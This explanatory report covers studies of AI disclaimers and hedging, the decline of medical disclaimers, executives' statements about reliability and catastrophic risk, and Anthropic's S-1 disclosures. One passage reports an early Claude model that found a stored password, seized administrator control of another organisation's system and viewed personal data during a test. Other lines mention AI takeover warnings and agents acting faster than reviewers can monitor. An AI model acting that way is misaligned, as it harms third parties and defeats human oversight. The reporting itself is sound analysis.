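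Even a long course may not be enough to protect people from plausible errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those given ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

### Placement and repetition

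There is little evidence on where to put a disclaimer. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short passages of advice with no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top. Placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.26 for the banner, so the ratings probably don't measure influence. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more because of it. A warning could plausibly backfire in this way, though the study can't show how common this is.

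The experiments also provide little evidence about what happens after months of use. Bo and colleagues showed participants the reminder at most four times, and they warn that its effect may fade as people learn to ignore it. It would be natural to ignore a notice that appears under every answer. If 2.5% of answers contain an error, 39 of every 40 notices appear under correct answers.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Some said they had checked answers at first but stopped as they came to trust the product. Most respondents (70%) said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, so a notice saying this would tell them nothing new. Respondents disliked such general statements and preferred instructions to verify the results, although some wanted to know how. But a message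 that people prefer won't necessarily change what they do. Three of the five researchers work at Google, which has an interest in how such notices are worded.

Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes. Eleven percent said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, but this can miss hallucinations, which often look like any other answer.

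### Doubt in the answer itself

A product can also limit its warnings to uncertain answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time, and could follow its links or search the web themselves. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...".

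People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time and were right 72.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% and 63.9% for people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. People who never saw the AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, which isn't surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

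The next table shows how often people answered correctly, depending on whether the AI was right.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was wrong. Hedges still helped people more when the AI was wrong than they hurt people when it was right, probably because they led some people to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

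Random hedging would be a bad policy for a more accurate product, where hedges need to appear mainly on wrong answers. In the table, a hedge lowers people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI is right and raises it by 8.4 when the AI is wrong. If those rough estimates held elsewhere, random hedges would lower people's overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, hedging every answer would lead to about 24 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 questions.

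Models have some ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, but their ordinary wording hides it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people judged how likely an AI's answers were to be correct. The study scored both people and models by AUC, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' normal explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

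Steyvers and colleagues then generated explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They analyzed only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and found that people were better at judging whether the answers were correct. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most participants lacked the knowledge to correct the model. Users can learn from a hedge that an answer is doubtful and still not know a better one. The models in these experiments are several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

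The exact wording also affects how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on those that began "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", though most people would struggle to say how these differ. Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 ratings per phrase. The paper also found that the people who rate answers for use in training tend to mark down text that expresses uncertainty. Training on those ratings therefore pushes models towards sounding sure, as do tests that reward guessing.

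Confident wording can lead people to rely on wrong answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) multiplied how often models gave confidently worded wrong answers by how often people relied on confident wording. The result was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

### Do people follow the links?

A notice telling people to verify an answer helps only if they do it. Kim and colleagues asked participants what they had relied on and also recorded their clicks. Participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One explained that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. Because habits varied so much between participants, the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for this, estimated a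 click rate of only 3% to 7% for a typical person and question. Surveys such as Kelley and colleagues' therefore probably overstate how much people check.

Links still seem worth showing. They make answers easier to check, and Blanchard and colleagues report that citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong ones. Explanations can make checking feel unnecessary, and the same paper reports that explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

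The people who most need to check an AI's answer may be the least likely to do so. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who were least sure of their own first answer adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who were most sure. Deferring when unsure is sensible if the AI is usually right, but it leaves nobody to catch the AI's errors.

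### Confidence scores and accuracy rates

Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed asked for a number, such as the percentage of answers that are wrong. An overall accuracy rate can't help anyone pick out the wrong answers, because it is the same for every answer. If a product is right 80% of the time and displays "80%" beside every answer, the figure is perfectly calibrated, but it can only raise or lower trust in all the answers together. It could still help a customer decide whether to use the product or how much time to set aside for checking.

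A confidence score for each answer can do more than a general warning, but only to the extent that the model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that such signals usually have an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. In its example, a model would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. A user who rejected low-scoring answers to reach the same error rate would lose the same share of correct ones.

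People respond to an AI's certainty, even when it misleads them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with AI advice. The AI's level of certainty affected their confidence more than the correctness of its advice did, though both effects were small. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which showing a system's numerical confidence improved people's performance, but they note that even experts often misread such numbers. In its design guidance, Microsoft suggests phrases such as "I am 60% confident that...". It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with real users.

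### The decline of medical disclaimers

Companies kept general notices on their chat pages, but models largely stopped adding specific warnings to medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted the answers that said the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. Their share fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

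The decline was real but less steady than those averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers. For medical images, the paper reports a 2025 average of 1.05%, which doesn't fit its own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the image type, which would put the average for the four 2025 models at about 10%.

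The researchers also didn't count advice to see a doctor, and they reached the models through APIs, which leave out any notice on the chat page. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the 0.97% may not hold for models on sale in late 2026.

O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* quotes an outside researcher, Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT, who suggests that companies may be dropping disclaimers to win trust and increase use. Better accuracy could be another reason, since models that read images more accurately tended to add fewer disclaimers. But the old disclaimers weren't well targeted. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer could lead someone to take a dangerous combination of drugs.

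### What a warning can honestly be said to do

Most users already know that AI answers can be wrong, so a general notice gives them little new information. Whatever its legal effect, deployers have no good evidence that it makes users check answers or protects them from wrong ones. A warning attached to a doubtful answer is more likely to help, provided that the flagged answers really are wrong more often and users have some way to check them. Even with the most effective reminder in Bo and colleagues' experiment, people followed bad advice 44% of the time.

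A deployer that wants to claim more for its warning can test it by showing it to some users and not others, and recording how many right and wrong answers each group accepts. It would need about 270 wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 56% to 44% in the share of wrong answers accepted. At an error rate of 2.5%, that means about 11,000 ordinary answers per group, so the deployer would probably have to plant errors and recruit people who agree to be tested.

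## Do executives' statements about AI risk mislead users?

Users also hear about AI errors from AI company executives, in interviews, at product launches and in documents for investors. Executives variously admit that their products are unreliable, claim that they are highly reliable or improving, and warn that AI could cause disasters. The admissions are mostly accurate. Launch claims are more likely to mislead users about error rates, because executives suggest that the product has expertise without saying how often it is wrong. Warnings of disaster may be sincere, but they give users almost no help in deciding whether to trust a particular answer, such as one about a lease.

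### What executives said and what tests found

In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the television programme *60 Minutes* that no one in the field had yet solved hallucination. *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says 'hallucination problems' still plague A.I. tech* (Daniel, 2023) reports that on the same programme Google's chatbot, Bard, described an economics book that doesn't exist. Pichai's statement was also consistent with an earlier public demonstration, in which Bard made a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope.

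Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known admission in June 2025, on the first episode of the company's podcast. He said it was interesting that people trust ChatGPT so much, because AI hallucinates and "should be the tech that you don't trust that much". The remark sounds less stern in context. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Warns Users Against Blind Trust in AI* (Chawla, 2025) reports that he also described relying heavily on ChatGPT as a new parent, for questions about nappy rash and naps, while reminding himself that it wasn't always right. A listener could conclude either that ChatGPT is unreliable or that it is reliable enough for questions about a baby's health.

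Two months later OpenAI launched GPT-5, and Altman said using it felt like talking to a PhD-level expert. In November 2025 Pichai warned people not to trust AI blindly, a warning that BGR's *Many AI Experts Don't Trust AI Chatbots* also reports.

The table lists these statements beside error figures from about the same time, most of which appear earlier in this report. The tests differ too much to compare the companies.

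| Date | Statement | Error figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Altman: don't trust AI that much | major errors in 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses and 22.0% of o3's |
| August 2025 | Altman: GPT-5 feels like a PhD-level expert | major errors in 4.8% of the reasoning model's responses and 11.6% of the faster model's |
| November 2025 | Pichai: don't trust AI blindly | 15% of AI Overviews wrong on Oumi's questions in October |
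| October 2026 | Anthropic: AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Claude Opus 5.5 wrong on about 17% of AA-Omniscience's hard questions |

Altman's June admission fits the figures well, but OpenAI didn't publish them until August, when it had a better model to compare with the old ones, so listeners in June heard the admission without them. The August claim fits less well. GPT-5 was a large improvement, but it still made a major error in one answer out of nine, and a client would replace an accountant with that record. BGR also cites an August test by NewsGuard, which rates news sources, in which ChatGPT repeated false claims 40% of the time. An expert should do better than that, though 40% isn't an everyday error rate, because NewsGuard tests chatbots on falsehoods that are already circulating.

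Pichai's caution is consistent with Google's terms, in which the company tells users not to rely on its services for medical, legal or financial advice. It is less consistent with Google's search page, where the company places an AI Overview above the links, inviting people to read it first and perhaps stop there.

Companies can make more useful claims about reliability than a comparison with experts. In 2025 AWS said that its Bedrock Guardrails could filter out over 75% of hallucinated responses, according to Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025). If 100 of 1,000 responses contained hallucinations, a filter that met this claim would let through fewer than 25 of them. A customer can test the claim, but it doesn't cover how many correct responses the filter blocks.

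### Do admissions shift the blame to users?

Critics say that companies encourage people to rely on their products and then blame them for doing so. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, partly on this ground. The complaint alleges, as quoted by Puresource News, that OpenAI's advertisements "do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong". If that is accurate, people who saw only the advertisements did not get the warning Altman gave podcast listeners.

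Companies also have a motive to keep such warnings out of their advertising. Axios argues that those raising money for the next big model have to keep making bigger promises, and that talk of unreliability would undercut them. Chatbots could show how confident the model is in each answer, but Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2, told Axios that companies have no real incentive to add this feature: "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption."

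Defenders reply that the admissions are true, and that users would know less if executives kept quiet. Sanders partly agrees. He advises people to "trust, but verify", and thinks they should use generative AI twice as much as they do. He also thinks hallucinations would matter less if users understood that the technology makes predictions and doesn't verify facts.

The defenders are right that an accurate admission doesn't mislead anyone by itself, but the critics have a good point about how companies then advertise. Altman's remark shows that he knew people trusted ChatGPT more than he thought they should. A company that knows this and still leaves errors out of its advertising is relying on a warning that it expects many customers to miss.

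Contract law makes the imbalance worse. A merger clause can keep a launch boast out of the contract, but the company can still cite its warnings as evidence that it took care, as OpenAI did successfully against Mark Walters. A warning on a podcast would help a company less than the on-screen warnings helped OpenAI, because the company would have to show that the user had heard the podcast.

### What users hear and believe

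Axios concludes that users aren't listening to the industry's warnings. Its examples from May 2025 include a US health department report that cited nonexistent studies and a newspaper supplement that recommended made-up books under real authors' names. The lawyer Damien Charlotin recorded more than 30 legal decisions that month in which lawyers had used hallucinated material.

These cases show that some professionals didn't check their work, but not whether they had heard the warnings. News stories also leave out the lawyers who looked up every citation. Ignorance probably isn't the main reason people fail to check, since most of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed that month already knew that generative AI makes mistakes.

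The experiments on warnings described earlier tested messages shown with the answers, not remarks in interviews, so they don't settle the question either. General notices had little measurable effect even when people saw them during the task. A remark heard on a podcast months ago would probably have less effect, though Altman's authority might make it more memorable.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show one group Altman's podcast remark, a second group his description of GPT-5 as an expert, a third group both, and a fourth neither. They could then give everyone the same mix of right and wrong answers and record which ones people accepted. Without such evidence, neither critics nor defenders can say how much executives' words change what users do.

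### Do warnings of disaster advertise the product?

Some executives also warn of dangers far greater than wrong answers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. In September 2026 he warned that in six months to a year an AI might be able to take over the whole internet by directing a swarm of agents. He called for slower development the same month, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call.

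Critics suspect that such warnings are a way of advertising the technology's power, and there is some support for this. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and that the company courts business customers by stressing safety. Executives' conduct can also make their warnings look insincere. Daniel points out that Musk was setting up his own AI company when he joined more than 1,100 people in calling for a six-month pause in 2023.

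Other evidence suggests that the warnings are sincere. People with less to gain from them say similar things. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who quit in September, saying that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague who put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Anthropic also delayed training its next base model for more than a month to improve security, although it did so to prevent theft of its models and intellectual property, which also protects its business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's plans as ruling out most forms of slowing down unless the whole industry does the same. That means Anthropic risks less by calling for a slowdown, but it doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, since a company that slowed down alone might lose its customers to rivals.

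Sincere warnings could still mislead users about ordinary errors. Someone who hears that AI might soon take over the internet could reasonably assume that it can read a lease. But one company's models can be excellent at one task and unreliable at another. Claude has written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, yet Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong on about one in six of AA-Omniscience's hard questions. The warnings might equally make people more cautious about everything AI produces, and finding out which effect is larger would take an experiment.

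Talk of catastrophe doesn't have to distract from everyday errors, though critics also say that it does. OpenAI published a hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra in the same month that Altman backed a slowdown. Regulators can look at both as well. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC's October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic covered marketing materials as well as security incidents.

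Defenders say that forecasts of disaster concern different risks from everyday errors, which is mostly true of chatbots that only answer questions. A model's error rate on questions about leases is little guide to whether it could help somebody build a weapon. For agents, the two kinds of risk overlap. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes an early Claude model that kept working on an impossible test task. It found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed someone's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models in this and three similar incidents had tried to evade oversight. They could reach real systems because a mistake in setting up the tests left them connected to the internet. An ordinary human error and a model's failure to stop were enough to cause a serious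 security incident.

### Which statements can the law reach?

Altman's comparison of GPT-5 with a PhD-level expert is hard to challenge because he was describing how it felt to use, which is closer to puffery than to a measured claim. A deployer that used the same phrase to sell tax advice would take a larger risk, since the FTC required DoNotPay to have evidence before comparing its product with a lawyer. An earlier podcast remark wouldn't help that deployer much, because consumer law looks at the overall impression an advertisement makes, and most people who see it won't have heard the podcast.

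Forecasts are even harder to challenge. Humanity's survival wouldn't disprove Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, because that estimate implies at least a 75% chance of survival. A claimant would probably have to show that Amodei didn't believe the estimate or hid facts that contradicted it.

Florida's lawsuit could test how far an executive is responsible for such statements. The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable for what the complaint calls "reckless and willful conduct". According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the ten-count suit accuses both Altman and OpenAI of breaking the state's law on deceptive practices. The fraudulent misrepresentation count is against OpenAI. ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI claiming its downplaying safety issues* (2026)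 reports that the state accuses the company of misrepresenting its products' reliability as well as their safety.

OpenAI could cite Altman's podcast remark to show that its chief executive openly told people not to trust ChatGPT too much, while Florida could cite it to show that he knew about the problem when the company left it out of its advertisements. The complaint also covers violence, self-harm and children's use of ChatGPT, so a court could decide the case without ruling on accuracy claims.

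In October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, who said the company claims ChatGPT is safe "while it's giving dangerous medical advice". OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young people and that "no system can be perfect". Neither part of the reply shows parents how often those protections fail.

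These allegations do not establish that any executive's remark misled anyone. The FTC may eventually produce stronger evidence. It has demanded that Anthropic executives testify, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). With testimony and internal documents, it could compare what executives knew about errors with what their companies told customers in marketing.

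US regulators have found a company's claims about AI misleading when the claims were specific enough to check. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, settled with Presto Automation, a maker of restaurant software. Presto had said that its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders, but people had to step in on most orders. The case concerned the company's public disclosures, not a chief executive's remark in an interview.

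### What Anthropic tells investors about errors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document that a US company files with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. A careless sentence in an S-1 can cost a company far more than one on a podcast, because people who buy the shares can sue if the final version contains a false statement about something important or leaves out a fact needed to stop it being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The protection that US law gives to many companies' forecasts doesn't cover a first public offering.

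Calling a statement an opinion gives a company only limited protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for the opinion. Suppose an AI company wrote "we believe our assistant is reliable" in its registration statement and didn't mention an internal audit that had found errors in 20% of answers. Investors could argue that the opinion was misleading even if the directors believed it.

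Anthropic's warnings to investors go further than what it tells customers:

| Subject | What Anthropic tells customers | What it tells investors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | outputs may contain "material inaccuracies" even if they look accurate | harm from outputs could lead to claims for negligence, failure to warn and breach of consumer protection law |
| Human checking | financial advisers' recommendations remain subject to human review | agents may act before a person can intervene, and may work too fast for reviewers to monitor |
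| Cap on damages | businesses can recover at most 12 months' fees | the caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims about agents |

ConductAtlas found the first row's warning to customers in a version of Anthropic's consumer terms dated October 2025. It is better than "AI can make mistakes" because a customer who reads it learns that detail and specificity can make a wrong answer look right. But few customers will see it if they read terms as rarely as the internet users in the study that Newman and Sawicki cite.

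The second row matters most for agents. Almazora reports that Anthropic has emphasised human review while selling Claude to financial advisers. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) describes the company's warning that an agent might alter records or process a financial transaction before anyone can step in. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) also describes the warning about the limits of human reviewers. Both messages can be true, because an adviser can approve a recommendation before sending it but can't always approve each of an agent's actions. A customer who heard only about human review might expect it to catch errors it can't.

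The warning about damages comes from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, which described the prospectus in September, before Anthropic made it public. The company is consistent here too, since it can write a cap into a contract and still doubt that every court would enforce it. But knowing about that doubt would help a customer decide whether to sue.

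These warnings describe what an error could cost Anthropic, which is what investors need to know, but they don't give Claude's error rate. Investors can price the risk of lawsuits without knowing the error rate for questions about leases, but a customer who relies on the answers needs that rate to judge them.

Companies also have to be careful not to describe a known problem as merely possible. In 2023 a federal appeals court let Facebook's shareholders pursue a claim that the company had presented misuse of users' data as only a risk when it had already happened. By the same reasoning, a company that knows its chatbot gives wrong answers every day shouldn't tell investors only that it "may" do so. Anthropic avoids describing its most serious incidents this way by disclosing that four models reached outside systems.

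Commentators disagree about how candid the filing is overall. Its section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with Meta's 15,600, and Mills calls it unusually candid. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger "quite a lot", mentions the risk of extinction only briefly and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. The section's length doesn't settle the disagreement, because companies planning to go public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings, told CBS News.

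The State of AI explained in September that if Anthropic described the danger of AI as bluntly as some of its staff do, plaintiffs' lawyers could use the description against it. If it played the danger down, its employees' public statements would contradict it. Companies face the same difficulty with ordinary errors. Publishing a high error rate gives claimants evidence, and hiding it risks a claim that the company misled investors.

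Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else, and that AI needs a second prospectus to cover them. Securities law won't require one, because it compensates people who lose money on shares, not customers who act on a wrong answer.
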